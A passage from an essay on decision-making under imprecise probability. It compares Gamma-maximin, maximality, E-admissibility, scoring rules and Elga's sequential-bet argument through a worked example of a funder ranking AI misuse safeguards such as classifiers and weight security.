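Researchers have recently built worst-case rules into machine-learning systems, where they can set the true probabilities and repeat a choice many times. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research. The agent learns from rewards, represents some of its uncertainty by sets of probability distributions, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expectation.

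In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could reset both probabilities at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. The agent's worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The test shows that an arbitrary prior can lead to a bad choice, which is a much weaker result than showing that a worst-case rule beats a sensible prior.

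In a second test, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first arm was a trap that sometimes produced a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not use such a probability. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the true world.

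| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lost it a lot of reward. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 pulls of the worse arm.

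The test left out Bayesian agents with moderate priors. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1 percent chance of the large loss on each pull. If so, the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses an average of 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian who knew which arm was which would then avoid it if the probability of a risky world was above 4 percent. A funder who thought the two kinds of world equally likely would be just as cautious as the worst-case agent. The same paper includes a problem in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy, somewhat as an attacker might respond to a new safeguard. But the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the problem did not test how it handles unknown probabilities.

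In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) address the weakness shown by the half-reliable safeguard. They note that rules such as Gamma-maximin can accept a known but severe risk if it is favourable on average. They therefore apply Gamma-maximin only to the part of each loss above a threshold. They set the threshold to reduce the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10 percent.

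They tried this in a simulated medical triage task, where sending home a patient with sepsis carries a loss of 20, unnecessary precautions a loss of 6 to 8, and appropriate care a loss of at most 2. The training data included only about six septic patients with one unusual set of symptoms. Compared with a system that minimised average loss using a single estimated distribution, the new method reduced the average loss in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7, while the overall average rose from 1.63 to 1.97. This trade is worthwhile if the losses are set correctly. But the same rule with credal sets from a different method roughly tripled the average loss, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. When the training data included 30 of the unusual cases, the two kinds of credal set gave almost the same result, with worst-case averages of 6.49 and 6.36. The rule's benefit therefore depended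 heavily on how the researchers built the set, at least while data were scarce. A funder who builds her set from expert judgement has no test data to show her if it is too wide.

In a second task, a simulated car could take a long detour or a short route through three hazardous cells, each with a 10 percent chance of a crash. Löhr and colleagues varied the number of times the agent had observed each hazardous cell, from one to 50. An agent that relied on observed crash frequencies and maximised average reward crashed on about 27 percent of drives. Adding the threshold rule without a credal set did not help while data were scarce, because an agent that had seen no crashes estimated the chance of a crash as zero. The agent with both the threshold rule and a credal set never crashed. After one observation of a cell without a crash, its credal set still allowed a crash probability of up to 0.85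 for that cell. After 20 such observations, the maximum was 0.09.

The cautious agent took the detour, which always returns 14 points. The short route returns 20.4 on average, including crashes, so the cautious agent scored lower on the task's own scale. Whether it made the better choice depends on how bad a crash is. The researchers fixed that in advance, but a funder has to decide it.

The agent had observed every ordinary cell 1,000 times without a crash, and even then the worst plausible chance of crashing somewhere along the detour was 4.6 percent. Löhr and colleagues note that with too few observations of those cells, the detour would no longer be the better route in the worst case. Few AI safeguards have a comparable record, so a funder looking for the safest one may find that every option has a bad worst case.

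## Is it more honest to report that safeguards cannot be ranked?

Gamma-maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret can all rank safeguards, but only by adding an attitude to uncertainty that does not come from the evidence. Suppose the funder, before choosing a rule, asks an analyst what the evidence alone shows. He can give her a ranking or tell her that the evidence does not support one.

Whether it is more honest to report that safeguards cannot be ranked depends on what we ask of an honest report. It should match the evidence, match what the analyst thinks, and not leave readers with false beliefs, but these standards can conflict. An analyst who is convinced, on a hunch, that 90 percent of attacks will come through the hosted service states his opinion truthfully if he writes 0.9, but he goes beyond his evidence. A report can also be accurate in every line and still mislead people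 who read only the first one.

### Three reports on the same safeguards

In the four-safeguard example, the probability p that the next serious attempt comes through the hosted service is between 0.3 and 0.7. The analyst could write any of the following.

- *A point ranking.* Classifiers avert the most expected harm (5.2 units), followed by weight security (4.8), supplier screening (4.5) and identity checks (2.6).
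- *A ranking with sensitivity analysis.* Our best estimate of p is 0.52. On that estimate, classifiers come first (5.2 units), followed by weight security (4.8), screening (4.5) and identity checks (2.6). The evidence allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7, and weight security comes first if p is below 0.5.
- *A statement of incomparability.* The evidence allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7 and does not favour any value in that range. Classifiers and weight security each avert 3 to 7 units in expectation, and screening averts 4.5. None of these three is better than another for every p. Identity checks avert less than classifiers and less than screening for every p.

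The point ranking matches the evidence worst. Nothing in the evidence singles out 0.52, and at 0.49 the top two safeguards would change places. The funder can't see this from the report, so she may well take the gap of 0.4 units as a finding. The ranking might be sincere, if 0.52 is what the analyst thinks, but he may have written it only because the funder's form had a box for a number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Kaplan calls this practice false precision and objects that being forced to name a number doesn't give anyone a reason for it.

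The other two reports contain almost the same facts but differ on whether the analyst has a best estimate. If he thinks p is about 0.52, the statement of incomparability conceals an opinion that the funder might want to use. If he has no such opinion, the first two sentences of the ranking with sensitivity analysis misdescribe what he thinks, though the rest of it is true.

Readers can misunderstand a statement of incomparability too. They may think that the three safeguards are equally good, or that the analyst knows nothing, although he has ruled out identity checks. They may also conclude that the funder's choice makes no difference. But the next attempt will take one route, and if it comes through the service, classifiers will avert 10 units and weight security none. The analyst should therefore write that the evidence does not show whether classifiers or weight security is better, and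 that the answer depends on whether p is above 0.5.

### The case for leaving the ranking open

The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes how far evidence favours one answer over another (its balance) from how much evidence there is (its weight). Suppose that 5,200 of the last 10,000 attempts came through the service and that future attempts will be similar. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for p then runs from 0.51 to 0.53, and classifiers rank first throughout it. An analyst with no records might also estimate p at 0.52 and get the same ranking from that single number, but he would have no evidence for it.

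As with the two coins, someone who prefers single probabilities can report the weight of evidence by stating how far one more observation would move the estimate. The funder would find this useful, and it requires no credal set. But classifiers rank first at 0.52 regardless of the amount of evidence, so the ranking alone does not show how little there may be.

The width of a range is not a reliable measure of weight either. If two equally trustworthy sources disagree about how attackers behave, the range may be wide even though evidence is plentiful. An analyst who reports a wide range should therefore explain whether the evidence behind it is thin or conflicting. More data of the same kind would help if the evidence is thin, but if it conflicts, the funder needs to find out why the sources disagree.

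Peter Walley wrote, "There are limits to the power of reason." When there is little information, he thought, no amount of careful reasoning will reveal a uniquely reasonable course of action. At p = 0.5, classifiers and weight security are equally good. That is a definite judgement about them, even though an orthodox Bayesian can say that a probability of 0.5 already expresses suspended judgement. The encyclopedia describes a measure of how far evidence is lacking on a claim: 1 minus the lower probability of the claim and minus the lower probability of its denial. For the claim that the attempt will come through the service, this is 1 – 0.3 – 0.3, or 0.4. For anyone with a single probability it is always zero, as though there were evidence on every question and no gaps in it.

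Levi applied the same thinking to groups, and a panel of experts has an extra reason to avoid a single ranking. Suppose one adviser thinks that an attack through the service has a probability of 0.1 and would do 40 units of harm, while another thinks it has a probability of 0.8 and would do 5. Both expect a perfect classifier to avert 4 units and screening to avert 5, so they agree that screening is better. If the panel averages their probabilities and their estimates of harm, the classifier averts 0.45 × 22.5, or about 10 units, which reverses the ranking that both advisers share. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that when members differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise between them is certain to respect every preference they share.

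DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues against relying on best guesses to compare the total consequences of two strategies. Many possible consequences have not occurred to anyone, and he thinks we cannot trust our intuitive comparisons to account for them precisely enough. He is concerned with much more than the next attack, but overlooked possibilities can also change the narrower comparison. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the attempt takes a route the analyst has not listed, and that on this route any safeguard might avert up to 10 units more than any other. At p = 0.3, classifiers have an advantage of 1.1 units over identity checks if the attacker uses a listed route. Weighted by the 90 percent chance of a listed route, that advantage is 0.99 units. The unlisted route could reduce it by up to 1 unit, which would reverse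 the ranking. Even the clearest verdicts in the example therefore depend on the list of routes being nearly complete.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a critique of the argument, objects that it is unclear how well we must understand a problem before we can trust a best guess about it. DiGiovanni acknowledges some version of this difficulty. It doesn't show that no threshold exists, but it does mean that an analyst who declines to give a best guess should explain why the problem is too poorly understood for one.

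### What single answers can hide

Andy Stirling, who has studied scientific advisory bodies and served on them, made a political case against single answers in *Keep it complex* (2010). He reviewed 63 studies of the economic costs of different energy technologies' effects on health and the environment. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so policymakers who read only one of them would have seen little reason for doubt. But results across the 63 studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and the overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A government could therefore have justified nearly any energy policy by citing a respectable study.

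Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional". He thinks experts should set out each reasonable interpretation of the evidence and its assumptions, and leave decision-makers accountable for the choice. His model is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. In the four-safeguard example, the analyst could tell the funder to buy classifiers if she thinks p is above 0.5 and weight security if she thinks it is below. The analyst could add that screening has the smallest maximum regret, and that weight security leaves the least harm in the worst case if stolen weights would do twice as much damage as misuse of the service.

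His evidence that decision-makers can use such advice comes mostly from his own experience. In 1999 he and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked policies on genetically modified crops under different assumptions. Several civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, saw the value of the results at once. The episode is a reason not to assume that readers can't cope with an open answer, but it concerns one minister and comes from someone who was promoting the method.

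He also maintains that single answers are the easiest to manipulate for political ends. In *Towards a more convivial politics of science* (2019), he adds that the apparently precise language of probabilities hides deep difficulties, and that the advice to "keep it simple" helps people maintain privilege by pretending to be in control. He concedes that plural advice is not a panacea and is still subject to political pressure, though it can make that pressure more visible. His argument is strong against the bare point ranking. It gives much less reason to choose between the other two reports, since a ranking with a good sensitivity analysis is already conditional advice.

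### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Lohn proposes a different way to report what an expert does not know, using two measures from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. An expert states three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die with three unseen sides, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the Belief is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

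Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance. This gives 1/3 for the die. The same probability can therefore come from very different triplets, and very different probabilities can come from the same Belief. He illustrates this with the two groups who put the likelihood of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and 0.25.

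| Group | Certainty for (Belief) | Certainty against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

On these figures, the groups agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. Their probabilities differ 250-fold because the sceptics think they have considerable evidence against catastrophe, while the concerned group thinks almost nothing is known either way.

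Lohn chose the triplets to show what is mathematically possible, and nobody had asked the two groups for them. He notes that what their members said points to a real difference in Belief. The concerned group found it significant that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. There is also reason to doubt the conversion formula where ignorance is high. It gets 0.25 for the concerned group by dividing one tiny number by another. The same reasoning gives 1/3 for the die, and it assumes that the unseen sides resemble the visible ones.

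The method becomes less certain when an analyst combines experts' judgments. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. The analyst must decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. If they represent certainty, the analyst multiplies the experts' figures to get 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest.

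| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The same two opinions can thus yield a Plausibility of 1 or 0.042. Both rules assume that the experts are independent, and Lohn recommends another method when the experts are interpreting the same evidence. He admits that it is an important shortcoming to have several techniques whose results vary so much and are sometimes strange. He also warns policymakers to be as sceptical of experts' statements about the strength of evidence as of their probabilities, and he does not know which would be more accurate.

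Lohn mainly wants to improve communication, but his brief does not test whether readers understand the two measures. Someone who hears that catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.9985 may think it nearly certain, when the figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy. The funder's range of 0.3 to 0.7 becomes the triplet [0.3, 0.3, 0.4], which is compact but does not show where the ranking changes. Lohn also wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to add his questions about evidence for and against. If the analyst followed this advice, his report would look more like a ranking with sensitivity analysis than a statement of incomparability.

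### The case for giving a ranking

Roger White and Adam Elga think that rational people should have exact probabilities. White objects to sets of probabilities because apparently irrelevant news about a coin can widen a person's opinion of it, and Elga because someone with a set may turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit. In an example from Elga's own paper, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to believe that there is one correct probability that the next object will be toothpaste, which is awkward for Elga's side. But defenders of exact probabilities can attribute this to the limits of our reasoning. Miriam Schoenfield, for example, has argued that evidence always supports a precise probability, although people with limited powers of calculation need not arrive at it. If she is right, the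 analyst's range partly describes his own limitations, and he may serve the funder better by giving his closest approximation.

The funder also has to buy something. If the analyst declines to rank the safeguards, she will have to rank them herself, probably with less knowledge of the evidence. Experts often notice patterns that they can't put into words, so an estimate of 0.52 may contain real information even if the analyst can't justify it. The philosopher Jon Williamson adds that we learn more about a person's opinion by making them name one price for a bet than by letting them refuse all but very favourable odds. One could object that having to choose does not create evidence, and that the funder can pick a safeguard without anyone claiming it is better, but this doesn't show that the analyst's hunch is worthless. If he has one, and especially if his past hunches have been good, he should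 report it and label it as a hunch.

Critics also point out that the limits of a credal set are no better grounded than a single probability. An analyst who can't justify 0.52 can't justify exactly 0.3 and exactly 0.7 as limits either. If we replace an arbitrary number with a set, we might then have to replace the arbitrary set with a set of sets, and so on without end. Williamson thinks the sensible place to stop is a single probability. Defenders of credal sets usually answer that we should add only as much complexity as the problem needs, and that a single probability is too simple because it can't represent suspended judgement.

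The objection is weaker for the comparison that matters most to the funder. The ranking of classifiers and weight security reverses in the middle of the range, so the two stay incomparable if the analyst moves either limit a little, whereas moving the point estimate from 0.52 to 0.49 reverses the ranking. Here, a finding of incomparability depends less on arbitrary numbers than a ranking does, even though it uses two of them. The critics are right about comparisons that reverse close to the end of a range, such as the one between weight security and identity checks.

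If an analyst has a best estimate, the ranking with sensitivity analysis seems the most honest of the three reports, because it includes his opinion and also gives the range and the point at which the order changes. If he has no best estimate, the statement of incomparability is more honest, provided it includes the same details. The bare point ranking is hard to defend in either case.

### Can anyone score a range for accuracy?

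A single probability has one advantage that a range lacks, which is that we know how to reward people for reporting it honestly. Suppose the analyst reports q. After the attempt, he pays a penalty of (1 – q)² if it came through the service and q² if it did not. If his real opinion is p, he expects a penalty of

p(1 – q)² + (1 – p)q² = (q – p)² + p(1 – p).

His report does not affect the last term, so he does best only by setting q equal to p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

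Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for credal sets. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published a similar result in 2012. Suppose an analyst's opinion is exactly 0.52 and a colleague's credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.7. To encourage the analyst to be honest, a rule must give reporting 0.52 a strictly better expected score at p = 0.52 than reporting the range. To encourage the colleague to be honest, it must make reporting the range do at least as well as reporting 0.52 on every distribution in the set. But p = 0.52 is one of those distributions, so no rule can meet both conditions. Singh and colleagues also show that a rule that merely never penalises honesty must give every forecast the same score.

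Track records are no better at exposing vagueness. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives one definition under which a series of ranges is calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. Someone who gave a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for each of 100 attempts would pass if between 30 and 70 of them came through the service. Someone who always gave a range of 0 to 1 would pass whatever happened. A forecaster can therefore protect a reputation for calibration by widening the ranges.

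Supporters of imprecise probability take the problem seriously. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, acknowledged that the field's methods lacked a rigorous justification in terms of accuracy. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, proposes penalties that average two types of error and sets a more modest goal than strict propriety. Each coherent imprecise opinion should be admissible under at least one penalty, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every outcome and better in some. Konek claims progress towards this goal but has not fully reached it. Fröhlich and Williamson's *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (2024) ties the evaluation of a range to a particular decision problem. Singh and colleagues note that this work covers only decision-makers who judge by the worst case, and that even for them good scores and good calibration do not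 always go together.

Singh and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by adding randomness. In a simple version, the funder asks the analyst for a range, draws a point in it at random, and uses that point as her probability. She scores him on that point with the penalty above. He knows her method of drawing but not the result, and he uses the same draw to choose a probability from his true range. If she draws the point a quarter of the way along his reported range, he calculates his expected penalty using the point a quarter of the way along his true range. If he reports honestly, the two points are the same on every draw. If his true range is 0.3 to 0.7 and he reports 0.5 instead, his expected penalty is about 0.013 higher on average.

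The scheme works only if the analyst adopts the funder's draw as his own probability. Someone who has suspended judgement has no obvious reason to adopt it, and if he doesn't, the impossibility returns.

How much this should count against ranges depends on the funder's question. Scoring requires outcomes, and serious attempts to misuse AI are rare. A single attempt could not show whether 0.52 was a better estimate than 0.48, so she probably won't be able to score either kind of report on p. Single probabilities have a greater advantage on questions that resolve often, such as forecasts of laboratory trials. Even there, if a tournament rewards only exact numbers, people will give them without having an exact opinion. According to Singh and colleagues, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler found that attempts to score ranges can also reward false precision.

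### Pleading incomparability to buy the cheapest safeguard

Suppose that a developer chooses and pays for the safeguard while other people bear the harm, and that identity checks are the cheapest option. With the original list and credal set, maximality rules them out. The developer can bring them back by first dropping screening from the list, on the grounds that suppliers will not cooperate, and then lowering the bottom of the range for p from 0.3 to 0.1. At p = 0.1, classifiers avert 1 unit of harm and identity checks avert 1.3, so neither is better on every distribution. The developer announces that the remaining safeguards cannot be ranked and buys identity checks. Identity checks avert at least 1.1 units less than classifiers would anywhere in the original range.

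Point rankings can also be manipulated, sometimes with smaller changes. A developer that finds classifiers cheaper than weight security only has to estimate p at 0.51 instead of 0.49, and nobody who sees only the ranking will notice. This supports Stirling's view that single answers are easier to manipulate. With a range, the developer must at least publish limits that other people can dispute. Even the widest range would not make identity checks acceptable while screening was on the list, because screening averts more harm on both routes.

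The developer may also be telling the truth. If classifiers cost half as much as weight security, a developer choosing between them can fairly say that the evidence does not show which averts more harm. It may then choose on price, but it can't claim that this leaves no one worse off. If p is 0.3, the public bears 4 more units of expected harm than it would with weight security. Incomparability doesn't favor either safeguard, so the developer still has to explain why its own savings should decide. One check on its sincerity is whether it also says the safeguards can't be ranked when saying so would cost it money.

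Experts who advise on the range can be strategic too. Singh and colleagues warn that a forecaster who knows exactly how a decision-maker will resolve a range may shape it to get a particular decision. For instance, if a funder announces that she will use Gamma-maximin, anyone who favours screening has a reason to move the lower limit for p from 0.46 to 0.44. She can reduce the temptation by asking for the range before announcing the rule, or by asking someone with no stake in the choice to set the range.

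A developer that claims its options are incomparable would be much harder to suspect of a pretext if it disclosed:

- every safeguard it considered, with prices, and its reasons for leaving any out
- the limits of the credal set, who chose them and why, and whether they did so before seeing which options the limits would permit
- the probabilities at which each comparison changes direction
- its analysts' best estimate, if they have one
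- what decided the choice, and how much more expected harm other people could bear as a result.

For the identity checks, the first item would show that screening had disappeared from the list, and suppliers could confirm or deny that they had refused to cooperate. The third item would show that identity checks are better than classifiers only if p is below 1/7. A regulator could then ask the developer for evidence that fewer than one attempt in seven will come through the service.

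## Do these rules forgo sure gains when decisions come one after another?

So far the funder has made a single purchase, but developers and public bodies more often approve safeguards one after another. A rule that permits more than one option at each step can then permit a series of decisions that is certain to turn out worse than another. The economist Peter Hammond raised this problem for E-admissibility in 1988. In his version, either option at the first step can lead to a sequence that is not best under any plausible distribution, as Bradley explains in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019). Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a simpler case to argue against credal sets in general.

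### Two bets on one toss

Elga's case works with any uncertain event, such as one toss of a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Someone who cares only about money, and values every dollar equally, hears about both bets in advance. She decides whether to accept A and then immediately whether to accept B, learning nothing about the coin in between. If she accepts both, she wins one and loses the other, so she gains $5 for certain.

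If x is the probability of heads, A is worth 15 – 25x and B is worth 25x – 10. A person with an exact probability accepts A if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so she never refuses both. But suppose her probability for heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A is then worth between –$5 and $12.50, and B between –$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility let her refuse each bet. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have earned her $5 however the coin landed.

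Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this. He admits that he has no further argument for this premise and asks readers to picture the case vividly. He then argues that every rule for credal sets either permits the double refusal or has some other serious fault, and concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. If he is right, a funder who finds classifiers and weight security incomparable is not perfectly rational. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, cites Elga's argument as a reason not to worry about arguments like DiGiovanni's, which rely on imprecise probabilities.

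### Buying classifiers and weight security in turn

Suppose the funder can now afford more than one safeguard. She learns that she will be offered classifiers and then weight security. Each has a price of 4 units, meaning that the same money would avert 4 units of harm elsewhere. The safeguards' effects add, so buying both averts 10 units whichever route the attacker takes. As before, the probability p of an attempt through the hosted service lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

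| Plan | Expected net benefit | Range | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | never |
| Classifiers only | 10p – 4 | –1 to 3 | 0.6 or more |
| Weight security only | 6 – 10p | –1 to 3 | 0.4 or less |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

If she judges each offer in isolation, maximality and E-admissibility permit her to accept or refuse each one, so she may end up with any of the four plans. Gamma-maximin does worse because it requires her to refuse both offers, as buying has a lower expectation of –1 and refusing gives a certain 0. Minimax regret happens to get this case right. The largest regret is 1 if she buys and 3 if she refuses, so she buys each safeguard.

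If she compares whole plans, all these rules reject "neither", because "both" is better by 2 units under every plausible distribution. Maximality and E-admissibility keep the other three plans, while Gamma-maximin chooses "both".

The two methods differ because lower expectations are not additive. Each safeguard has a lower expectation of –1, but the pair has a lower expectation of 2, not –2, because the worst case for classifiers, p = 0.3, is the best case for weight security. Expectations under a single value of p are additive, so a funder with an exact probability reaches the best plan even if she takes the offers one at a time.

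The problem arises only at certain prices. If each safeguard costs less than 3 units, each is worth buying on every plausible distribution. Between 3 and 5, refusing both forgoes a certain gain. Between 5 and 7, buying both guarantees a loss. At a price of 6, for example, each safeguard nets between –3 and 1 unit, so maximality permits her to buy each of them, but the pair is certain to lose 2 units.

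### Looking ahead to the second offer

Elga originally counted Gamma-maximin among the rules that permit the double refusal. Sahlin and Weirich defended Gamma-maximin in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Chandler proved in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that it never permits refusing both bets if the person looks ahead. The funder can reason backward from the second offer. If she has already bought classifiers, adding weight security guarantees her a total of 2 units, while stopping leaves a lower expectation of –1, so she will buy it. If she has refused classifiers, weight security on its own has a lower expectation of –1, so she will refuse it. The first offer is therefore a choice between both safeguards and neither, and she buys classifiers.

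Chandler's proof requires her to be certain that she will follow the rule later, keep the same range for p and remember what she bought. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his criticism does not apply to Gamma-maximin, but pointed out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley adds that a rule that ranks every option works against one purpose of credal sets, which is to leave some options unranked.

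The more permissive rules let the funder refuse both offers even when she looks ahead. E-admissibility permits either answer to the second offer, whatever she did about the first, so she cannot predict her second choice. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to buy or refuse weight security. At p = 0.3, refusing classifiers then has an expected value of 1.5 units and buying them 0.5, so E-admissibility permits her to refuse. When weight security is offered, refusing is best at p = 0.7, so she may refuse again. Chandler proves in a similar way that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all permit the double refusal even with full foresight.

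Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, thinks the defence of Gamma-maximin also fails, because people with imprecise opinions cannot predict their own choices. She imagines a bookmaker who offers two bets at ten o'clock, loses the betting slips and offers the same bets again five minutes later. Someone with imprecise opinions might, on a whim, accept both bets the first time and refuse both the second. If such wavering is typical of imprecise opinions, people who hold them cannot count on following a strict rule at the second offer.

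This describes an undecided person well, but an organisation can make itself more predictable. If the funder has published her range for p and committed to Gamma-maximin, anyone can calculate her answer to the second offer. The objection is stronger if someone else will make the second decision, perhaps with a different range.

### Tying the second choice to the first

Another way to prevent the double refusal is to let the first choice constrain the second. Elga considers several proposals of this kind, along with the simpler idea of acting on the midpoint of the range.

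The midpoint rule tells the funder to act as if p were 0.5. Each safeguard then nets 1 unit and she buys both. Elga objects that if her evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it would be strange for it to fix exact prices. (In the erratum he credits Sarah Moss with an even worse problem, which is that someone who follows the midpoint rule may bet in ways that no single probability would support.)

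A second proposal narrows the credal set after each choice. If the funder refuses classifiers, she discards every value of p above 0.4, because buying them would have been better at those values. Weight security then nets at least 2 units, so she buys it. But her refusal gave her no evidence about attackers, so she has no reason to change her opinion of them. In Elga's example, the proposal would require someone who puts on a raincoat to become more confident of rain.

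She could keep her opinion unchanged and resolve to buy weight security if she refuses classifiers. Elga replies that once she has refused, she faces the same choice as a funder who never received the first offer. Buying weight security would have the same consequences for both, so if that funder may refuse it, she may too. He finds it implausible that she must keep to a plan merely because she made it.

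*Credal Dilemmas* (2015) was a later attempt to improve on these proposals. As Bradley describes it, Moss has a person "identify with" one member of her credal set at a time and act on its probabilities. The person may switch to another member, but only rarely and not as a strategy. Refusing both safeguards is not best at any value of p, so she won't do it unless she switches between the offers. A switch is unlikely when the bets come seconds apart, but much more likely between annual budgets. A funder who identified with p = 0.35 one year and p = 0.65 the next would refuse classifiers the first year and weight security the second.

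Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats permissibility as vague. An act's permissibility is indeterminate if some plausible distributions favour the act and others oppose it. Refusing either safeguard alone is such an act, but refusing both is definitely impermissible, because every plausible distribution opposes it. The theory correctly rules out refusing both, but the funder cannot use it to identify which of the two refusals was the mistake.

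Under Rohan Sud's rule, which Bradley also discusses, she must avoid any first step that could become part of an inadmissible sequence. Refusing classifiers is such a step and buying them is not, so she must buy classifiers. But if weight security had been offered first, she would have had to buy that instead. The order of the offers would determine which safeguard she is sure to have, although the order does not affect how much harm either one averts.

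Bradley's counterexample applies to all three theories. He presents the two choices from Ellsberg's urn one after the other, each with its own draw, and the first marble is returned before the second draw. No single probability strictly favours both of the usual choices (red, then blue or yellow), so Moss's theory cannot explain them without systematic switching, and Rinard's and Sud's theories rule them out. All three theories require a series of choices to be best under one distribution, which is why they succeed with Elga's bets but fail here. A person who thinks that exactly one third of the marbles are blue would be indifferent in both choices and might pick the same bets, but a slightly bigger prize for blue would change her mind. Bradley thinks that a real dislike of unknown odds should persist despite such a small change.

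How much this matters depends on whether the Ellsberg choices are rational, and the experiments do not show that they are. Bradley also concedes that the cases differ, since Elga's two bets depend on one event and the Ellsberg bets depend on two. The counterexample is therefore most damaging to people who adopted credal sets to justify the Ellsberg choices. A funder who adopted them because she had little evidence about attackers can accept it more easily.

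### Is it enough that a rule doesn't require the loss?

The remaining reply is that maximality and E-admissibility do permit the double refusal, but that this is not a serious fault. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. As Bradley summarises their position, an acceptable rule may permit a sure loss but must never require one. They take the same view of free information in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), where they prefer rules that only allow people to avoid it to rules that require them to avoid it.

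Levi went further and endorsed this consequence. He saw no obligation to act on the same distribution in two separate decisions, and thought that requiring this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's judgements of probability. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at favourable odds. Seidenfeld was unsure whether the definition fitted people with imprecise probabilities, but he was sure "that cowards may be rational".

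For a single decision-maker who can see both offers coming, the reply is good enough. Maximality permits her to refuse both, but it also permits her to buy both, and she can see that buying both is better by 2 units. The rule also lets her adopt a policy of comparing plans whenever she can. But the reply assumes that someone considers the two offers together. If two teams each handle one offer and toss a coin when the rule permits either choice, they will refuse both safeguards one time in four. Their average net benefit is 1 unit whatever p is, half of what they would get for certain by buying both.

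### Separate teams and budget rounds

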